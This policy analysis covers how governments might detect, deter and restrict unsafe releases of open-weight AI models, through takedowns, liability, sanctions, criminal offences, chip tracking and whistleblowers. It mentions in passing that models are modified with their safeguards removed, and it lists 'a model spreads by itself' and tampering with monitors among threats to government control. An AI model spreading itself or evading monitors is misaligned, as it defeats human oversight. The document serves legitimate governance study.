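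Hosting sites can automatically block exact copies of a file by matching its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single weight or storing the weights less precisely changes the fingerprint. Sites could catch lightly altered versions by comparing the weights themselves, but this would not work on files that users had encrypted before uploading.

### Removal by hosting sites

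On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan, as The Gradient (2022) recounts. He had fine-tuned an open language model on posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for racism, and then let it write about 30,000 posts there. He also put the weights on Hugging Face. People downloaded them over 1,400 times, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*

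Hugging Face first disabled only the tool for trying GPT-4chan on its web page. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion opened by KCramer, the company's chief executive explained that it thought researchers could learn from the model. Other users replied that the greater danger came from people who downloaded it and automated their abuse. Hugging Face then rushed out a feature for restricting access and later blocked downloads indefinitely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the Worst AI Ever*.

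Another user had meanwhile copied the model to the Internet Archive, whose record for *GPT-4chan Model* (Kilcher, 2022) dates the copy to 7 June, four days after the video. When a researcher complained in the discussion that his software could no longer load the model, the user posted a link to the copy. The block therefore stopped people who relied on the usual one-line command, but anyone who read the discussion could still find the model.

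Meta had less control over the spread of its LLaMA model. It announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers. A week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta sent takedown notices to hosting sites. GitHub, a code-sharing site, removed a tool for downloading the weights more than two weeks after the leak, but by then programmers had adapted LLaMA to run on laptops. BitTorrent has no central host that could delete the file, so people kept sharing it. In July, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

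Meta's takedown notices relied on copyright law, which protects American hosts from certain lawsuits if they promptly remove material after a complaint. This gives the victim of a leak a quick remedy, although it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. The remedy does not work against a team that wants its own model to circulate, because that team would have to make the complaint. A government that wanted such a model removed would need a separate legal power.

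Removing files from one site can also lead users to move them to another. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Users organised an archiving effort and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Fewer copies would have remained easy to access if the main sites had acted together and without notice.

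Hosts would also have to look for altered versions. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared with the safeguards deliberately removed. Hugging Face hosted thousands of such versions of various models.

### Duties and liability for hosts

A law can require hosts to remove material instead of leaving the decision to them. Under the US Take It Down Act, platforms must delete intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from a person who did not consent to their publication. The duty does not extend to the models that produce the images. In February 2026 the UK government promised to make chatbot providers protect users from illegal content, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. That could restrain a company that runs a dangerous model for the public,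 but not someone who runs it at home.

American officials have considered much stricter rules for hosts of Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that the White House discussed an executive order in 2025 that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who opposed regulation stopped this plan and several others, but support for a ban grew again after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026.

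By November the Trump administration had not imposed restrictions on Chinese AI companies. It was considering a milder rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to answer customers. Disclosure might embarrass such companies into switching, but it would do little to stop criminals from using the models.

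A security guarantee would put far more pressure on hosts than a duty to remove models they know are dangerous. Suppose a model earns a host $10,000 a year and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million claim. The expected cost is $50,000, so the host would drop the model, even if it was worth millions to customers. If the host were liable only after ignoring a specific warning, it could keep the model and respond to complaints.

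Too much liability could also push users towards hosts that cooperate less with the authorities. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models would "drive startups to sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. OpenAI competes with those models, but the warning is plausible. Truth on the Market argues that the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. They can't do this for users who have moved to another host.

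How well these rules work depends on the size of the model. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) claims that bad actors would need a platform such as Hugging Face or a cloud company, both of which a US ban can reach. This is roughly right for the largest models. DeepSeek's V3 needs nine data-centre chips, which would cost about $270,000 at $30,000 each, so most users have to rent them. But the claim is wrong for models that fit on a $2,500 gaming card, because users can run them without a cloud company and get the files through BitTorrent instead of Hugging Face.

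### Sanctions and purchasing rules

Sanctions put pressure on the developer. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that copy American models through distillation. One option was the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before sending a listed company certain goods, software or technology. A House committee had already passed a bill in April to authorise sanctions over such copying, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

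A listing could cut off Moonshot's access to chips and discourage it from publishing its next model, but files that people had already downloaded would still work. These sanctions would also punish a company for how it built its model, whether or not the model was dangerous. A team that trained an equally dangerous model without copying anyone would avoid them.

Banning downloads altogether may be illegal in the United States. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) suggests this is why every restriction that Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchases. In December 2025, for example, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. An exemption for "informational materials" in the main US sanctions law would likely be one obstacle to a wider ban. Judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban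 TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether it covers model weights.

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen proposed extending the purchasing bans to Chinese models in all federal systems and in high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The wider bans could protect a power company from hidden flaws in a model it uses, but they would not protect it from an attacker who uses the same model.

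### The UK offence on AI tools for child abuse images

Britain has gone further for one type of model. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the term would cover a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

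The offence was not yet in force on 28 July 2026, when the official text still marked it as "prospective". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) had written that the Act would take effect on 29 June, but section 72 needs its own start date. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a July list of provisions in force, mentions image generators under intimate image abuse, but that probably refers to a separate offence in section 99 of the Act, which covers tools for making fake intimate images.

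Section 72 protects people who can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what they had. A hosting company is not liable if it did not know about the model when a user uploaded it and removes it promptly after finding out. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the law targets offenders who optimise existing models, for instance by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims. The developer of a general image model that offenders later adapt would not be guilty.

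Such an offence is fairly easy to write because a model built to make abuse images has almost no legitimate use. Even so, Parliament included defences for the intelligence services, the media regulator Ofcom and people investigating crime, and let ministers authorise testing by others. By contrast, thousands of security companies need models adapted to find software flaws, so a ban on possessing such models would require a very broad exemption or a system of licences.

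Possession offences can also apply to old copies. The same Act made it illegal from 6 November 2026 to possess certain violent pornography, including images that people had obtained earlier, as PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. Police cannot verify that everybody has deleted their files, but the threat of prison gives ordinary owners a strong reason to do so. Officers who find a banned model while searching a suspect's computer also don't have to prove that it caused harm.

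### Files for 3D-printed guns

American attempts to keep gun designs offline show how long a legal fight over published files can last. In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed published plans for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to remove them because it might have exported weapons data without a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

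Defense Distributed sued in 2015. A federal court refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued, and an appeals court upheld that refusal in 2016. The Trump administration settled the case in June 2018 and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish. The group put files online on 27 July. Four days later, a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states, and in November 2019 he ruled that the government had acted unlawfully.

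In 2020 the government moved control of such files from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The Seattle judge blocked this transfer as well, but an appeals court reversed his order in April 2021 because Congress had not allowed courts to review the decision. Anyone who wants to post ready-to-print files for a gun online may still need a licence under the Commerce Department's rules.

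The files stayed available on other websites throughout these eight years. The court orders restrained the government and Defense Distributed, but other people who already had copies could keep sharing them. The restrictions did make the best-known source less convenient, since the group at times sold files only to American customers instead of offering them freely. It is unclear how many people gave up as a result.

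Large models are somewhat harder to share than gun designs. A gun design may be only a few megabytes, small enough to email, while V3's 671 gigabytes take about 15 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. But society can survive many incidents involving printed guns, so a restriction that prevents most people from printing them does some good even if a few still succeed. A similar restriction on model weights would be much less reassuring if each person who got around it could start a pandemic.

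### Does an imperfect ban help?

Critics say a ban would stop only people who obey the law. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would block legitimate companies and researchers, but criminals abroad would still download the files. A rush to ban Chinese models is also bound to fail, according to an analysis in Just Security.

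MacCarthy would ban only models that fail a mandatory safety assessment. He points out that governments forbid guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people break those laws. In his view, a ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would not want to look for them. He accepts that a ban would be hard to enforce abroad.

Both sides can be right about a ban, because its effect depends on the harm. Suppose 10,000 people would use a model for fraud, each with a one-in-a-million chance of also causing a catastrophe, and five experts want to cause a catastrophe, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. If a ban stopped 95 per cent of the fraudsters but none of the experts, it would prevent most of the fraud but barely reduce the risk of catastrophe.

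| | Without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| People committing fraud with the model | 10,000 | 500 |
| Chance that a fraudster causes a catastrophe | 1% | 0.05% |
| Chance that an expert causes a catastrophe | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Total chance of a catastrophe | 23.4% | 22.7% |

These invented numbers illustrate why MacCarthy's comparison works well for fraud or abusive images. Each extra user does extra harm, so stopping most of them is worthwhile. The critics have a better case when the danger comes from a few experts who will find a copy anyway. Without the five experts, though, the same ban would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. A ban could therefore help even with catastrophic risks if the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are amateurs who give up easily.

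A ban would also hinder defenders who use open models, a drawback the table leaves out. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, says they can outperform commercial ones at cyber defence, according to The Decoder. Exempting defenders would reduce this problem, but each exempt organisation would hold another copy that someone could steal.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

Governments can also make a model less dangerous by fixing the software flaws that an attacker would use it to exploit. Closed models have recently reached new cyber capabilities four to seven months before open ones, which gives defenders some time. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to search software for flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts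 US AI Policy Toward National Security*. He also ordered officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

That same day, Anthropic said it was expanding defenders' access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

The value of a few months depends on how quickly people install patches. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, about 6 per cent are still vulnerable after four months and 1 per cent after seven. If they take six months to patch half, the figures are 63 and 45 per cent. Slow patching is common with old hospital equipment, which staff cannot easily switch off or replace. A patch can also help attackers, who may compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then target anyone who has not updated.

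Defenders have less time to prepare if an open model is the first to gain a dangerous ability. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. The US government may not detect a dangerous ability in an open model early, because its voluntary reviews reportedly exclude open-weight models.

In biology, governments can control some of the materials. Özcan and colleagues call for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, in which the manufacturer checks the requested sequence against those of dangerous organisms and asks who the customer is. Unlike a takedown, screening works whichever model the customer used and wherever it came from. But a customer can look for a company that does not screen, or make short pieces of DNA on a laboratory machine. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many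 of them. After software makers updated their programs, about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work still got through.

Some defences, such as vaccines, cannot be ready in time. The first COVID-19 vaccines received emergency approval almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and most people waited longer for a dose. Defenders have recently had less time than that to prepare for cyber capabilities, and nobody can finish a vaccine before knowing which pathogen to expect. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and monitor sewage for new diseases in advance, because these measures work against many pathogens. They would slow an outbreak but might not stop it.

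Anyone with a suitable image model can turn photographs of a person into sexual images, and the victim may not find out until other people have seen them. People whose photographs are already online can do little to protect themselves in advance, so victims depend mainly on hosts that remove the models and images quickly, and on police who can find the people making them.

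## Can regulators find and deter the teams that matter?

Regulators can probably find most of the companies that train the largest models, because there are only a dozen or so and they use enormous data centres. A small team that adapts a published model is much harder to find, and an order to stop a release, a licensing law or a ban on possession has little force against people officials can't identify. Fines also do little to deter a team that can't pay them.

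### How many teams are there?

Nobody keeps a register of AI teams, so the best starting point is a count of models. Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. Many developers reveal little about their training, so some of the compute figures are estimates from test scores. On models with known compute, this method was wrong by an average factor of 2.2.

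Only 12 companies made the 33 models. They include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also less obvious names such as the Saudi oil company Aramco.

In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 such models by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 projection ranged from 61, if investment stalled, to 528, if it boomed and spread across more developers.

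A fixed threshold covers more models each year because companies keep spending more on training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would equal 4 per cent of the largest run two years later, and companies well behind the leaders would have passed it. More efficient training also keeps some dangerous models below the threshold. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number of models manageable, but they would miss more small models.

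A model can also become more capable after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a small model can sometimes match a larger one if it does more computation while answering. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini when it generated many answers and repeatedly combined them. Software tools can have a similar effect. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw. A regulator who measured only training compute would have missed both improvements. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want regulators to oversee companies, cloud services and finished AI systems as well as models. But a small team running its own machines might escape that oversight too.

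Far more teams can reach 10²³ FLOP. Training at that level costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026). Epoch AI knew of 11 models above this level in 2020, 81 by 2024, and at least 324 by May 2025. If each developer had made 2.75 of them, the average for the 33 largest models, about 120 teams would have made the 324. Small developers probably publish fewer models each, which would raise the number of teams. A reasonable guess is that 200 teams can now train a fairly capable model from scratch.

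Some of these teams are easy to find even though no threshold covers them. In September 2026 the organisation Open Athena started training a model of 535 billion weights on donated chips (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026), and anyone can follow the run's progress online. The model uses 23 billion weights for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens, so the run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

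The number of teams that can adapt a published model is unknown but certainly in the thousands. Epoch AI left adaptations out of its projections because they are so hard to track, and counted DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model.

### What imperfect detection means

Suppose there are N capable teams, each has a probability a of attempting an unsafe release, and officials detect and stop each attempt in time with probability d. An attempt gets through only if officials miss it, so the chance that at least one does is

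P = 1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))ᴺ.

This has the same form as the formula for the unilateralist's curse, with an added term for the chance of stopping each team. If each of 200 teams has a 2 per cent chance of making an attempt, and officials detect 95 per cent of attempts, the expected number of attempts is four and the chance that at least one gets through is 18 per cent.

| Case | Teams | Chance that each attempts | Detected in time | At least one gets through |
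|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 2% | 95% | 18% |
| Half as many teams | 100 | 2% | 95% | 10% |
| Each half as likely to try | 200 | 1% | 95% | 10% |
| Half as many missed | 200 | 2% | 97.5% | 10% |
| Weaker detection | 200 | 2% | 90% | 33% |
| Much weaker detection | 200 | 2% | 50% | 87% |
| Largest developers only | 12 | 2% | 95% | 1% |
| Ten times as many teams | 2,000 | 2% | 95% | 86% |

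Halving the number of teams, the chance of an attempt or the share of attempts that officials miss reduces the risk by the same amount. In practice, the number of teams matters most because it varies widely, from about a dozen at the frontier to thousands that can fine-tune. Detection matters next most, because a fall in the detection rate from 95 to 90 per cent doubles the number of missed attempts. Even 90 per cent would be remarkable against small teams, because officials who learn of a release a day after the upload are too late to stop it.

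If these figures describe one year and the odds stay the same, the chance of at least one unsafe release over five years is 63 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe is lower, since many unsafe releases would do limited harm.

The formula also assumes that officials miss each attempt independently. If instead a single blind spot made them miss every attempt in one year out of 20, and they caught every attempt in the other years, the yearly risk would be only about 5 per cent, but about four unsafe models would get through in the bad year.

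### Why a fine may not deter

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A person who thinks only about money will break a law if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a team would gain $200,000 from an unsafe release and has a 5 per cent chance of being fined $1 million. The expected fine is $50,000, so the release is profitable. To deter the team, the state would have to raise the fine above $4 million or the chance of a fine above 20 per cent.

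Becker's reasoning suggests that the state can save on policing by combining a low chance of detection with a very large fine. This fails when the offender has little money. A team with $300,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so a 5 per cent chance of being fined gives it an expected loss of at most $15,000. To outweigh a gain of $200,000, the state would have to catch such teams more than two-thirds of the time. If the team had less than $200,000, a fine would not outweigh the gain even if the team were certain to be caught.

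Lawyers call such a team judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, even when they don't deliberately break any rules. For example, a team with $300,000 could spend $161,000 of it on the tests budgeted earlier. If testing cut the chance of causing $50 million in damage from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it would save society $750,000 on average. But it would save the team only $4,500, because the team cannot lose more than $300,000, so a team that considered only its own money would skip the tests.

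A very rich company has a different reason to ignore the same fine. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so avoiding a $1 million fine would not justify delaying a launch by a day, even if the fine were certain. It does have more to lose in other ways, such as through lawsuits or the loss of large customers and government contracts.

Detection stops some attempts and discourages others. If officials caught 95 per cent of teams, the expected fine in the first example would be $950,000, and few profit-seeking teams would try. Officials also have more time to punish a team than to stop it, since investigators can still identify the team months after it has published a model.

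### Control before release, insurance and personal liability

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability for harm with safety rules set in advance. Rules work better when those who cause harm cannot pay for it or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and both are true of many small AI teams. Liability works better when the people taking the risk understand it better than the regulator does. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator must check everyone. A developer usually knows its own model best, but an under-resourced team may not know whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

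Compulsory insurance could make a poor team behave more like a rich one, though a rogue team would not buy a policy. In the previous example, an insurer that covered the full $50 million would need to charge at least $1 million for an untested model and $250,000 for a tested one, so the team would save money by paying for the tests. But $250,000 is nearly as much as the fifteen people in the earlier example spent on computing, and many volunteers would give up if they had to pay it. Insurers also have little data from which to price a new kind of disaster, and could not cover one that cost hundreds of billions.

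Lawmakers could instead make the people behind a company personally liable. If the members of a five-person team had another $200,000 each, the state could collect the whole $1 million fine, but the team's expected loss would rise only to $50,000. The threat of prison could be a stronger deterrent. If each member would pay $1 million to avoid a prison sentence, a 5 per cent chance of one is equivalent to a $50,000 loss for each of them, which is more than a one-fifth share of the gain.

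Longer prison sentences are a poor substitute for better detection. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. Personal liability could also scare honest researchers away from harmless work, especially if the law were unclear about which releases were unsafe.

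Fines probably would not deter a team that releases a model on principle. The students who replicated GPT-2 gave their model away, and a team that believes secrecy is the real danger may accept a loss. Persuasion might work on such a team, as it did on Connor Leahy.

### Could governments lose the ability to intervene?

If governments wait for proof of danger, the tools they need may no longer work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments, sorted into four groups, that could prevent governments from restraining advanced AI even if they later agreed that they should. The restraint Barnett has in mind is a ban on training above a set amount of compute, enforced by moving large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres.

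| Group | Developments | Can governments reverse them? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of hardware | Untracked chips; more widespread chip production; tampering with monitors | Tampering, yes; the others, with difficulty |
| Compute thresholds stop working | Decentralised training; more efficient algorithms; new methods; failed limits on research | Better algorithms and new methods, almost never; the others, with difficulty |
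| Dangerous models exist | Developers train or publish one; a model spreads by itself | Almost never |
| Politics | Dependence on AI; company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement; geopolitical change | Dependence and geopolitical change, with difficulty; the others, yes |

Barnett therefore considers only five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse. Governments could still win back states that refuse inspections, for example, but they cannot make researchers forget a more efficient algorithm.

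His third group concerns unsafe releases most directly. Because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, a government that fails to prevent the training must then watch a much larger number of small machines. Barnett thinks this may be too difficult, so he would rather stop anyone from creating a catastrophically dangerous model. He defines such models broadly, including any that could greatly help in building a dangerous successor or that someone could modify to do so.

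He proposes that governments track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop reliable ways to monitor chips, require companies to report on their models' capabilities, and begin talks with rival powers. New chips would work only if their location could be verified. Small buyers would face limits on buying chips directly and would rent computing from large providers instead.

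Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. He has co-written a paper on how to enforce such a halt. He describes his current proposals as cheap preparation that doesn't commit anyone to a halt. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could still accept most of them, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

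The limit on chip sales would affect small companies and universities immediately. Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. That reasoning supports acting soon, but a government can't use it to decide how much freedom or money to give up, because it would apply equally well at any date. Barnett accepts that his measures are less useful to governments that rely mainly on liability or company reports and can tolerate more risk.

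### Decentralised training

Rules based on large data centres would weaken if people could train frontier models on scattered machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. Large companies can link several of their own data centres, which governments can still find fairly easily. Communities can also pool computers over the internet, with no single owner.

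Covenant-72B is the largest completed community training run with a published account (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). At least 70 participants helped to train a model of 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. On average, about 17 contributed at a time. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so home computers could not take part.

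Participants trained their own copies of the model for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed summaries of the changes. The machines therefore spent about 94.5 per cent of their time training. The figure was about 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller community model.

Covenant-72B scored 67 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size, released more than two and a half years earlier in July 2023, scored 66 per cent. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims to have trained a larger decentralised model of 107 billion weights in July 2025. That claim comes from a press release, and the number of weights alone doesn't show how much training a model received.

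Ordinary computers can take part too, but on a much smaller scale. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eighteenth of the computing used to train Covenant-72B.

Before Covenant-72B was finished, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest community runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. The compute used in community runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If that continued while frontier compute grew fivefold a year, community runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

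Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at that scale but doubts that volunteers will gather enough computers this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. That would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk but fall far short of the frontier. Adding participants also makes training less efficient, and going from one copy of the model to eight is like losing a third of the computing power.

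Decentralised training is therefore not yet a major obstacle to policing frontier models. Small teams also do not need it. At V3's efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, renting the computing behind Covenant-72B in one place would cost about $770,000, and adapting a published model usually costs much less. The project was also easy to notice because it recruited openly and ran on a public blockchain, which Lidin and colleagues used to count the participants.

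### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres, as Barnett acknowledges, and this is the best evidence that governments could still monitor frontier training. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known site, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. The largest sites use almost a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a million American homes. A company could not easily hide one from its power supplier, let alone from satellites.

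But officials could track 99 per cent of the world's computing power and still miss enough for a very large training run. Epoch AI estimated the total at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. One per cent of that, equivalent to 157,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks at V3's efficiency if someone managed to bring the chips together.

Trade records give a rough idea of how many chips may already have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though errors in the records could explain part of it. At $30,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy 100,000 chips, or somewhat fewer once the rest of each server is included. Regulators can use such records to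 detect a large flow long after it happened, but not to find out who has the chips now or to detect a team that needs eight chips to modify a published model.

### Other ways to find a team

Whistleblowers are most useful in large organisations. If each person on a project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 10 per cent for a team of five, 64 per cent for 50 people and almost 100 per cent for 500. Employees influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a few close friends are clearly less likely to produce a whistleblower than a company with hundreds of staff.

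Rewards could encourage more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A share of the penalty would be worth little if the team had no money, so a government would have to offer a fixed sum instead.

Incident reports usually come from large developers, after something has gone wrong. A small team may not report an incident, but its victims can, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Making it easy for victims to report attacks and share evidence with investigators would therefore help with teams that no AI law covers.

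Cloud records help mainly to trace a team after a release, and only if it rented its computing.

Police and intelligence agencies can follow tips, watch criminal forums and infiltrate groups. These methods work well against rogue teams that recruit strangers or boast about their plans. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would have trouble hiding it. This scarcity doesn't help regulators detect fine-tuning, because thousands of people know how to do it.

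Regulators' easiest source of information is what teams publish. Many announce their plans or post early versions because they want users and recognition. Officials who read those announcements could offer an under-resourced team free testing before it releases anything, which might achieve more than threatening it.

### Do regulators have enough people?

Governments could afford to test most of the largest models. If the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP rises from 30 at the start of 2027 to 235 by 2030, developers will produce about 68 new ones a year. By the earlier estimate, each model would take three evaluators two months to test, so testing all of them would require 34 full-time evaluators and cost about $11 million a year.

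Regulators may find it harder to hire evaluators than to pay for the tests, since AI companies want the same people and can offer much higher salaries. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has many duties besides testing models.

Barnett suggests placing permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American nuclear plants, where it stations at least two per plant. At two per developer, 12 leading developers would need 24 inspectors, a modest number even if each needed several support staff. Covering 200 teams would take 400. Permanent inspectors make no sense for thousands of small teams that may work from home and disband after a few months.

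Regulators could recover their costs from the companies they supervise, as the nuclear commission does and as New York plans to do with large AI developers. The same fees would hurt small teams, so taxpayers would probably have to pay for monitoring or helping them. A sensible regulator would test base models and check their most popular adaptations, but it would still miss a rarely downloaded model that a handful of criminals found useful.

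### The cost of watching small teams

Closer surveillance would improve detection, but most of the people it affected would be innocent. Screening teams, like screening cloud jobs, would raise many false alarms. If ten of 5,000 small teams planned an unsafe release, a system that judged 95 per cent of teams correctly would wrongly flag about 250 others, and officials would be right about one flagged team in 27. Governments might be able to afford the investigations, but each one could expose a team's private messages, customer data and unpublished research.

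People also change their behaviour when they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell significantly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Researchers who study malicious software or biological risks might likewise avoid useful work if downloading a model or renting a few chips could prompt an investigation.

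Kembery points out that people who run small models on their own devices keep their data away from cloud companies. Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers towards rented computing would remove some of this protection. Kembery also warns that too much regulation could let a few people's values dominate, which is a particular danger when officials can decide which researchers look suspicious.

How much surveillance is reasonable depends on the harm it would prevent. So far, there is little sign that more capable models have caused a general rise in cyber incidents. Epoch AI reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected since the launch of Claude Fable 5. Such polls could miss a small rise or an attack on a single hospital, but they don't justify monitoring everyone who fine-tunes a model.

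Less intrusive measures would reveal some of the same information. Cloud providers could report only very large amounts of computing use and keep other records private until investigators obtained a court order. Police could concentrate on people who advertise models for a clearly criminal purpose. These limits would protect most small teams, but officials would be unlikely to discover a careful rogue team before it released its model. If a single release could kill millions of people, some governments would probably find that risk too great and accept much more surveillance.

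## What if the team is in another country?

A government that watched every small team at home would still be exposed to teams abroad, because people can download a file no matter where its publisher lives. Protection therefore depends heavily on the least strict country that can host a capable team. By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit what their developers publish. Researchers have proposed much closer cooperation, though their plans would detect large training runs far more reliably than small teams.

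### One lenient country

Criminals already use published models to attack targets in other countries. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). The hackers might have succeeded with another model, but none of those countries, except perhaps China, could have stopped DeepSeek from publishing this one.

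The earlier estimate of detection can show how much one lenient country matters. In that estimate, each of 200 capable teams has a 2 per cent chance of attempting an unsafe release, and officials stop 95 per cent of attempts. Suppose the teams are spread evenly across ten countries.

| Case | Chance that at least one unsafe release gets through |
|---|---|
| All ten countries enforce the rules | 18% |
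| Nine enforce them, one does not | 44% |
| Nine enforce them, but a tenth of their teams move to the lenient country | 61% |
| Nine enforce them, but half of their teams move | 90% |
| No country enforces them | 98% |

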